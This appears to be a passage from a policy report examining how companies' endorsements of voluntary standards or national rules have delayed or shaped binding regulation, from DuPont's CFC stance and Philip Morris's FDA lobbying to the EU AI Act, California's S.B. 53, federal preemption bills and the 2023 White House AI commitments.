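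DuPont changed its position in a statement sent out on 26 September 1986. It still saw no immediate hazard, but it now thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported an international agreement to do so. It added that companies could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if they had an incentive. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. They agreed to freeze production at 1986 levels from July 1990, then cut consumption by 20% by 1994 and by another 30% by 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

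*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls DuPont's decision the critical moment in the controversy. Maxwell and Briscoe interviewed company officials and found three reasons for the decision.

In 1985 British scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Nobody yet knew whether CFCs had caused it. But in June 1986 DuPont's scientists ran the standard models with realistic growth in CFC sales and found significant ozone loss in almost every case.

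Another reason was the fear of American law. The EPA said publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating, and DuPont's environmental manager thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An international agreement would bind European competitors too. DuPont had already seen American producers lose about a fifth of the world market because of American restrictions on spray cans, while European companies kept selling.

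The last reason was money. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and the two main types earned little profit. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the laboratories to develop them.

DuPont's endorsement probably brought the treaty forward, since it weakened the claim that the world could not do without CFCs and split the producers. But it was also meant to delay stricter national regulation, which DuPont was resisting in the same months. In 1987 the company told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten.

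Scientific findings had more influence on what came next. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, was still defending CFC production in a letter to senators. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by up to 3% over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* recounts. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont officials insisted that nobody had discussed profits in the week of the decision, which may be true because they had settled the commercial question two years before.

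DuPont could not control the law it had helped start. Congress taxed its windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and limited one family of substitutes that DuPont had planned to sell. Electronics companies, among its most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether.

### Philip Morris and the Food and Drug Administration

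In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, the largest American tobacco company, sued with four others, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Shortly afterwards Philip Morris began to say publicly that it wanted tobacco regulation.

McDaniel and Malone (2005) traced this change in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, using about 3,000 internal documents that Philip Morris had to release after a legal settlement. They concluded that the company mainly wanted to repair its image. In its own poll of March 2001, 50% of adults viewed it unfavourably, but this fell to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some law was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress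 of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

The company wanted regulation that was "tough" but "reasonable". It published some of its terms:

- The FDA should not be able to remove nicotine entirely or make cigarettes taste unappealing.
- Companies should keep the words "light" and "ultra light", which the National Cancer Institute found to describe cigarettes that were no safer.
- The FDA should judge a "reduced risk" cigarette by its effect on each smoker, even if its sale led fewer people to quit.

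Philip Morris left one of the main conditions of its support out of the published paper and its other public statements. It wanted to keep a clause in a 1965 federal law that bars states from requiring their own warnings on cigarette packets. Courts had read this preemption clause as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. When a Senate bill would have repealed the clause, the company's chief lobbyist told the senator's staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill that did so.

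Philip Morris also hid some of its support. In June 2001 an executive told *The Washington Post* that the company did not back a House bill by Representative Tom Davis, although its public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points for Davis. Other tobacco companies opposed the bill, and a Philip Morris lawyer told a congressman that their opposition was "actually a good thing" because it would stop people from seeing the bill as pro-tobacco.

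That bill failed, and so did a similar one in the Senate. In 2004 Philip Morris and the main health charities backed the same bill for the first time. It passed the Senate but died in negotiations with the House. McDaniel and Malone think the company probably knew the bill would die, but this is a guess because they had no internal company documents from that year. President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers.

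Critics had warned since at least 2001 that such a law would suit Philip Morris, the market leader. In UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), Malone urged caution about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company". In *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* FDA regulation, the advocacy site PR Watch charged that the proposed rules gave the company many, and probably most, of the measures it preferred.

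The final act supports this only in part. As Philip Morris wanted, it forbade the FDA to reduce nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes outright. But it banned "light" and similar words, required picture warnings over half of each side of the packet (the company had wanted text over a quarter) and required the FDA to judge reduced-risk products by their effect on the whole population. Philip Morris supported the law even though it lost on most of the terms it had published in 2001.

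Whether Philip Morris's support brought the law sooner depends on the starting date. From 2000 the company lobbied for regulation, which it had previously fought, and this must have made some Republican votes easier to get. But the law still took nine years, and it passed under the party from which the company had expected a worse deal. Counting from 1996 also takes in the company's part in defeating an FDA rule that was mostly due to take effect within a year. The country waited 13 years from then for a replacement.

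### When a rule costs rivals more

Denicolò argued that a company may want a tougher rule because the rule would raise its rivals' costs. The company can gain this way even if the rule makes its own product more expensive.

Suppose a large company makes a product for 8 and its rivals make it for 9. Competition among the rivals holds the price at 9, so the large company earns 1 per unit, or 100 on sales of 100 units. A new safety rule adds 1 to the large company's unit cost and 3 to its rivals'. The price rises to 12 and the large company's cost rises to 9, so it now earns 3 per unit. If the higher price cuts its sales to 60 units, it still earns 180. The rule would leave it worse off only if its sales fell by more than two thirds.

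A rule can burden some companies more than others in several ways. Testing a product or filling in an application may cost a small company as much as a large one, but the small company has fewer sales to spread the cost over. A ban may force everyone to use a technology that only some companies have. Limits on advertising may hurt brands that people don't yet know the most.

DuPont's case comes closest to the second of these mechanisms, a forced change of technology. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the big chemical companies as joint winners from the treaty and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. They call the companies' resulting alliance with environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy" and recommend that regulators look for more such coalitions. Falkner (2005) similarly argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the companies'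 control of the technology helped shape the ozone rules, whereas the usual view is that regulation simply forced the companies to innovate.

The evidence is weaker for Philip Morris. Advertising limits would plausibly protect the best-known brand, and the rivals' opposition fits that. But the documents McDaniel and Malone found are mostly about the company's reputation and lawsuits, and a company with the worst image in its industry may want regulation even if its market share stays the same.

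A rule can still be good when a supporter has an incentive like this. The ozone treaty benefited DuPont and also got rid of CFCs. But the supporter may stop helping once the rule would start to hurt it, as when DuPont argued against limits on its CFC substitutes.

### The four histories side by side

| | European cars | American websites | DuPont | Philip Morris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the companies endorsed | Their own target of 140 g by 2008 | Self-regulation of privacy | A treaty to limit CFCs | FDA regulation on its own terms |
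| Law in prospect | The Commission preferred a promise | None for adults until the FTC's request in 2000 | Strict American rules | Several bills in Congress |
| What they delivered | Slower cuts than promised | All four practices on 20% of the most-visited sites | Substitutes and, from 1988, an end to its CFCs | Lobbying for a law, after suing to stop the FDA |
| Binding rule | Adopted 2009, in force from 2012 | No general federal law by May 2025 | 1987, with a freeze from 1990 | 2009 |
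| From endorsement to adoption | 11 years | No adoption in at least 27 years | 1 year | 9 years |
| What else explains the timing | The Commission's choice of 1995 | A new FTC chairman and disputes over state laws | The ozone hole and fear of American rules | Party control of Congress |

Companies that endorsed their own standards waited longer for a binding rule than those that endorsed a law. This fits the suggestion that an endorsement's effect depends on what is endorsed, but only loosely. Philip Morris waited nine years for its law, only two fewer than the carmakers, and the dispute over state laws probably explains much of the websites' longer wait.

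These four famous cases, like the two disarmament treaties, are not a representative sample. Histories of regulation tend to leave out companies that asked for a law and never got one, and industries that kept their promises so well that nobody thought of regulating them. Both kinds of case would weaken the pattern, and we can't tell from these four how many there are.

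## How an endorsed standard can postpone or replace a law: technical standards, equivalence and preemption

The European carmakers' promise had no legal force, so it could delay a law only while governments chose to wait. A standard can also delay binding rules through the wording of a law. Legislators may leave the details of a duty to a technical committee that finishes late, accept compliance with another standard in place of their own requirements, or cancel local rules to make way for a national one. Each arrangement has a legitimate purpose, so a company can support it sincerely and still have fewer binding duties for a time.

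### European standards that came late

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include some used in the courts and some used to decide who gets access to education (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act states these duties in general terms. For example, it requires accuracy but sets no maximum error rate for a system that grades exams.

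European legislators have long regulated toys and lifts by writing the general duty into law and leaving the details to harmonised standards written by engineers. A company doesn't have to follow the standard, but if it does, authorities presume that it complies with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for AI, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

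The committee's deadline was the end of April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to prepare before the main high-risk duties began on 2 August 2026. The deadline slipped to August 2025 and then into 2026. By October 2025 the two bodies were aiming for the end of 2026, several months after the duties were due to start.

Legislators then postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that won final approval from the Council on 29 June 2026 and took effect in July. It delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as education, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

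The workload would explain much of the committee's lateness. The Commission wanted standards on ten subjects, and JTC 21 started before legislators had settled the text of the Act. The standards had to protect people's rights as well as their physical safety, and engineers have no agreed test for how much bias in a hiring system is too much. Consensus rules added time because national delegations comment on each draft and then vote on it. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let the most delayed drafts skip the final vote, which suggests they thought their procedure contributed to the delay.

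Companies supply many of the experts who write such standards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's involvement could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight. This concern is about the content of the standards and doesn't show that companies slowed the drafting. A company that expects the law to start on time wants the standard early, since otherwise it has to guess what an authority will accept. But if it thinks a late standard will postpone the law, it has an incentive to want the standard late.

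By the end of 2025 companies had good reason to think that late standards would delay their duties under the EU's AI Act. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day, but in November the Commission proposed one. Under its first version, the duties would have started only after the Commission had found that the standards were ready, or by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Any company with staff on the committee drafting the standards would have gained from slow drafting. The final text sets fixed dates, so slow drafting no longer postpones the duties automatically.

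Legislators chose to postpone the Act's main duties when the standards were late, but they had alternatives. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when a standard isn't ready, and legislators could also have let the duties begin without standards, though the first year would have been confusing. Lobbying may have made it easier to choose postponement, but the delay in the standards is enough to explain its length. The standards were delayed by about 20 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2026, and the main duties were postponed by 16 months.

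### A code that did not hold up the law

A separate set of duties in the same Act took effect on time, although the voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to meet them was late. These duties apply to companies that supply general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted the code, taking comments from nearly a thousand participants, and published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The duties began on 2 August, as planned.

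OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying and will probably have to answer more questions. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine either company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

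The code requires more than the Act on some subjects. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act deals relatively little with deliberate misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. A signatory that drops one of these measures may still comply with the Act by other means, but it will have to explain itself to an authority that can fine it, which the carmakers and the members of Responsible Care never had to do.

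Signing did bring some leniency. The Commission said that for the first year it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This made little difference to the public, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

The code's chairs could settle disputes themselves and publish, while JTC 21, which was drafting the high-risk standards, needed the agreement of national delegations. The code was also easier to write, since it covered a few dozen companies at most and legislators had no long list of products to consider. The starting date mattered too, because everyone knew that the duties for general-purpose models would begin in August 2025 with or without a code, so nobody could delay them by arguing over the text.

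By December 2026 the Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will treat signatories. Any further delay would come in enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues expect enforcement problems for reasons unrelated to endorsement, since the Act divides authority between national regulators and the Commission's AI Office, and governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need.

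### Following one rule and counting as compliant with another

On 12 August 2025, a month after the EU code came out, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, where legislators were considering S.B. 53. It proposed an equivalence clause, which treats a company as compliant with one rule because it follows another standard. Under the proposal, California would consider a frontier developer compliant with state requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code, or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

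OpenAI already had both. It had committed to the code in July, and since August 2024 it had an agreement to let the federal AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test its models. Under its own proposal, it would have met California's requirements without doing anything new.

The argument against duplication is reasonable. If a developer has to describe the same safety tests to regulators in Brussels and Sacramento in different formats, its staff spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on testing, and neither regulator learns anything extra. Small differences between definitions can also be expensive, because lawyers have to check each one.

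The amount of duplication depends on how much the rules differ. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, so a developer that has written a safety framework for California has already done most of the work for the other two states.

The proposal's effect on enforcement depends on whether a company has to follow the other standard or only sign it. Suppose a developer signs the EU code and then fails to report that someone has stolen its model. If signing is enough, California can do nothing about the failure, and Californians have to rely on the European Commission, which acts on behalf of Europeans. If California requires compliance with the code, it can still fine the developer for breaking it.

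The two standards OpenAI named also leave out things that California wanted. Under the EU code, developers give most of their safety documents to the AI Office in confidence, whereas S.B. 53 makes them publish their frameworks. A federal testing agreement is weaker still, because it is voluntary and the company can leave it. It covers testing models before release and includes no duties to publish or report, yet it would have replaced California's.

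California accepted only a small part of OpenAI's proposal. Under the final S.B. 53, the state may designate a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal text and avoid filing a second report, but the state can still punish violations of that text as violations of California law. Newsom signed S.B. 53 seven weeks after OpenAI's letter, so the proposal did not noticeably delay the law.

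OpenAI's letter also doesn't show that the company wanted no regulation. A company that sincerely wanted a single good standard might have written much the same letter, although it would have had less reason to include a voluntary agreement with no penalty.

### The case for one national rule

An equivalence clause leaves the state law in place for any company that doesn't use the clause, while federal preemption removes the state law for everyone.

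Technology companies mostly argue for preemption on grounds of cost. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information that could confirm them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. But very few of those laws are about catastrophic risk. By mid-2026, only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier safety.

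Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who wants more safety regulation, makes a better case. Illinois requires outside audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licences. He also points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and that the state has no realistic way to make it publish a fuller one. A federal rule could therefore be stricter in practice than the state rules it replaced.

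That argument is about an existing federal rule, but companies and politicians have mostly endorsed one that doesn't exist yet, and several proposals would have removed the state rules first. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which in Bullock's words would have put "essentially nothing" in their place. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That September a U.S. House bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), combined a temporary moratorium with a federal plan that officials had yet to write. In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

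### How the threat of preemption worked without a law

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up the task force against state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026, the White House then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a framework for legislation. The framework would let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual images of children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

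Neither document could cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argued in December 2025 that the president had no authority to do so. But a state legislator who fears losing federal money, or expects Congress to override the law next year, may not think a bill is worth pursuing.

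Legislators in at least three states backed away from AI rules after the order.

- In Virginia the threat to broadband money influenced lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).
- In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, had a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
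- In Colorado xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a version that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Utah is the clearest of the three cases. The bill had support, the White House intervened, and no federal duty took the bill's place. Fiefia plans to bring it back in 2027, so even if it passes, Utah will have waited about a year longer. The bill might have failed in the Senate even without the letter, since a committee vote doesn't guarantee a majority there.

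This delay is harder to connect to the companies. Their calls for a national standard made the White House's argument sound less like hostility to regulation, but Trump had his own reasons for opposing state laws. Companies also lost some fights over state laws. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The Commerce Department also missed the order's 90-day deadline for listing onerous state laws.

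### What Obernolte and Trahan offered in exchange

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, who would check them twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

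Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, drawn almost equally from both parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

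Bullock thought it would be fair for federal rules on catastrophic risk to replace state rules on the same subject. But he objected to the draft's phrase "specifically regulating". No earlier preemption law had used it, so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it, and he expected them to read it to cover more than state rules on catastrophic risk. He opposed the draft as written, although he considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed.

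Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle it, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on child safety, how people use AI and what the state buys. The narrower clause persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, to support the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement collected in the office's *What They're Saying*.

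### The gap between the old rules and the new one

In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the narrower clause may take effect before the audits can begin. The section on state laws has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. But the audits need licensed auditors, and nobody can get a licence until the Commerce Department has written the licensing rules, for which it has 180 days.

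If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, states would lose their power over audits that day, but the licensing rules would not be due until 28 August. Auditors would then have to apply, show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain their methods before a developer could hire them. If the department missed its deadline, as it did with the list of onerous state laws, the wait would be longer. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicts that the audit market "will take years to set up".

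Suppose the state rules give 60% as much protection as the federal rule will, and the federal rule starts 18 months after the state rules stop. During the gap, the public loses the equivalent of 10.8 months of the federal rule's protection (18 × 0.6). Once the federal rule starts, the public gains 0.4 of a month's worth each month compared with the state rules, so making up the loss takes 27 months, until 45 months after the bill became law. Under the June draft, CAISI's powers would have ended after three years, too soon to make up the loss. With a six-month gap, the federal rule would make up the loss in nine months.

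A gap between the state and federal rules is worth accepting only if it is short and the federal rule is much better. Supporters of the bill can avoid the gap by letting each state duty stand until its federal replacement is ready. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI developers, asked for this change while praising the bill. Companies would only have to spend a few more months complying with laws they already comply with.

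Two other parts of the clause could leave permanent gaps. The federal duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the strictest audits apply only to those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But the clause on state laws covers anyone who builds an AI model, so a state could not impose its own catastrophic-risk audit on a company too small for the federal one. The clause on incident reports is also broader than its title, since it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring them to be catastrophic. ARI feared that this kind of drafting could block state laws meant to protect patients and consumers.

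The word "new" may cause the opposite problem, because a court could read a ban on "new substantive obligations" as sparing duties that states had imposed before the federal law, including those in S.B. 53. The sponsors meant to preempt those existing duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Until a court decided, developers could argue that the state laws no longer bound them, and the states could dispute that.

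### The Senate's version

The bill that Senators Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were negotiating in September would have overridden state laws and created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters, adds that the negotiators were fighting over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

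Nobody published a text, so it is impossible to say whether state laws would have lapsed before the duty of care began. When the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

This stall delayed the federal rule but left the state rules in force. Delay in Congress is not always bad for regulation when a bill would preempt state rules. If the senators had quickly agreed on a weak duty and broad preemption, developers might have ended the year with fewer obligations than they started with.

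### A clause that spares stricter state laws

On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of a reworked FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stay in force and weaker ones would be preempted. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models.

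| Proposal | State rules it would override | For how long | Federal duties in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | 10 years | Essentially none |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, incident reports | No end date | The same, plus emergency orders to stop a model |
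| Senate draft, September 2026 | Rules on certain AI risks | Unpublished | Duty of care, power to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Unpublished | The July duties, plus audits of AI that helps build AI |

A federal floor largely closes the gap if officials compare state rules with the federal duties actually in force. A state audit requirement would then survive when the bill became law, because it would be more protective than a federal audit that no one could yet carry out. If officials instead compare state rules with the federal duties as written, the state requirement might lapse immediately and the gap would return. Trahan's summary doesn't specify which comparison applies, so the answer depends on the full text.

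Someone also has to decide what "more protective" means. If federal law requires one audit a year, a state law requiring two is clearly stricter. But a state might require two audits and allow 30 days to report an incident, while federal law requires one audit and allows 15 days. A court could compare the laws duty by duty, keeping the state's aud ​requirement but not its deadline, or weigh them as a whole and strike one down. Comparing duty by duty would be simpler and more protective.

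A floor takes away most of what companies wanted from a national law. Under a ceiling, a developer can accept federal audits because they replace three state laws and prevent dozens more, but under a floor it must undergo the audits and still comply with the strictest state laws. Schruers said at the December debate that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and a floor would not provide one. A company that withdraws its support when offered a floor may have wanted uniform rules, or it may have wanted to override state laws and accepted the audits only to get that. Its reaction would be more informative if Congress offered a ceiling with strict duties that started before the state laws lapsed, because a company that only wanted uniformity should accept that.

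The floor may also make the federal rule less likely to pass. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. By the end of November he had not signed on to Trahan's changes, though Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. The July version had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A Democratic House can pass a bill without Obernolte, but Trump has asked for a national standard that overrides the states. Developers will have only state laws to follow until he signs a bill or Congress overrides his veto.

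## Voluntary commitments and AI laws in the United States, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety promises to President Biden's White House. California became the first state to enact a frontier safety law 26 months later, and Congress still hasn't enacted one. The promises could have caused part of the wait, but any delay was probably in Congress, because Biden issued a binding order soon after the promises and three states have passed laws while they were in force.

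### The eight promises of 2023

The first companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and publishing what their models could and couldn't do. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

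In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the companies had kept their commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. They gave a company a point for each question where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

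The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored lowest, with 4, although Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero there, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. The 17% probably understates what companies did, because they have good reasons not to publish how they guard their weights and had promised public reports on only one of the eight subjects. Other points were easy to earn. A developer that publishes AI safety research gets a point for advancing it, even if it would have published the same research without promising anything. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report their progress after a set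 period, such as six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether a promise changed what a company did.

The July 2023 commitments were also limited to models more powerful than the best then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could release a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to test it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

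The audit suggests that the companies kept roughly half of their promises in the meantime, as far as outsiders could tell. It can't show whether those promises delayed a law.

### A binding order, but no statute

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023, about 100 days after the first seven companies made their promises. It directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. So the promises did not stop the president from imposing a duty on much the same subject. They may have made it easier, since the companies had little reason to object to reporting tests they had already agreed to run.

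But a president can cancel an executive order, and Trump cancelled this one soon after he returned to office in January 2025. A statute would have been much harder to undo. If the promises and the order together made a statute seem less urgent in 2023, the harm to the public began only in 2025, when the order was gone and only the promises remained.

After the order, the Biden administration asked Congress to legislate. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, studied AI and in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop it and put safeguards around it, but little came of that, AP reported. At the time, Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, and nobody was threatening to veto an AI law. Of the years since 2023, these are the ones when the companies' promises could most plausibly have affected whether Congress passed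 a law, because there were fewer other obstacles.

Even so, Republicans held the House, and Congress usually leaves technology companies alone even without a special reason. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has also stalled repeatedly. Warner's explanation was that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

### Four state bills

The 2023 voluntary commitments applied nationwide, so if they were enough to satisfy legislators, they should have satisfied those in California, New York and Illinois as well as those in Congress.

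California's S.B. 1047 came closest to imposing a general duty of safety. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. Before passing it, legislators weakened the bill by dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

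Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after getting many of the changes it had asked for, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these risks instead of the states. It had advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, so it could fairly claim to want regulation. But Congress was not about to pass anything, and OpenAI was using its support for a national rule to argue against a state rule that California's legislators had nearly finished.

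Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it targeted models based on their size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them. He also commissioned a report from outside experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency and third-party evaluation.

S.B. 53 mostly followed the first half of that advice. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Developers don't have to use an outside evaluator, but they must disclose whether they did. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic had also published its own model law that summer. Legislators didn't just copy it, since their version included security measures, such as protecting model weights, that Anthropic's left out.

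New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to S.B. 53. The Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version. But a month before the signing, a political fund partly financed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced a campaign against the Act's author, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

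Illinois's S.B. 315 of 2026 requires the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

| Bill | Main duties | Developers' positions | Outside evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047, California | Reasonable care, ability to shut a model down, yearly audits | Meta, Google and OpenAI against; Musk for; Anthropic cautiously for | Yes, from 2026 | Veto, September 2024 |
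| S.B. 53, California | Published safety framework, incident reports | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted other standards to count as compliance | Optional | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic for the final version | Optional | In force from January 2027 |
| S.B. 315, Illinois | Published safety framework, outside audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Compulsory | Law since 2026 |

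Two other California bills deal with AI auditors. S.B. 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. A.B. 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would require developers to hire an auditor. S.B. 813 would give them a reason to hire one, but it would also weaken the court case of anyone harmed by a certified model, even if the auditor had been careless.

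### Did the weaker laws get in the way of stronger ones?

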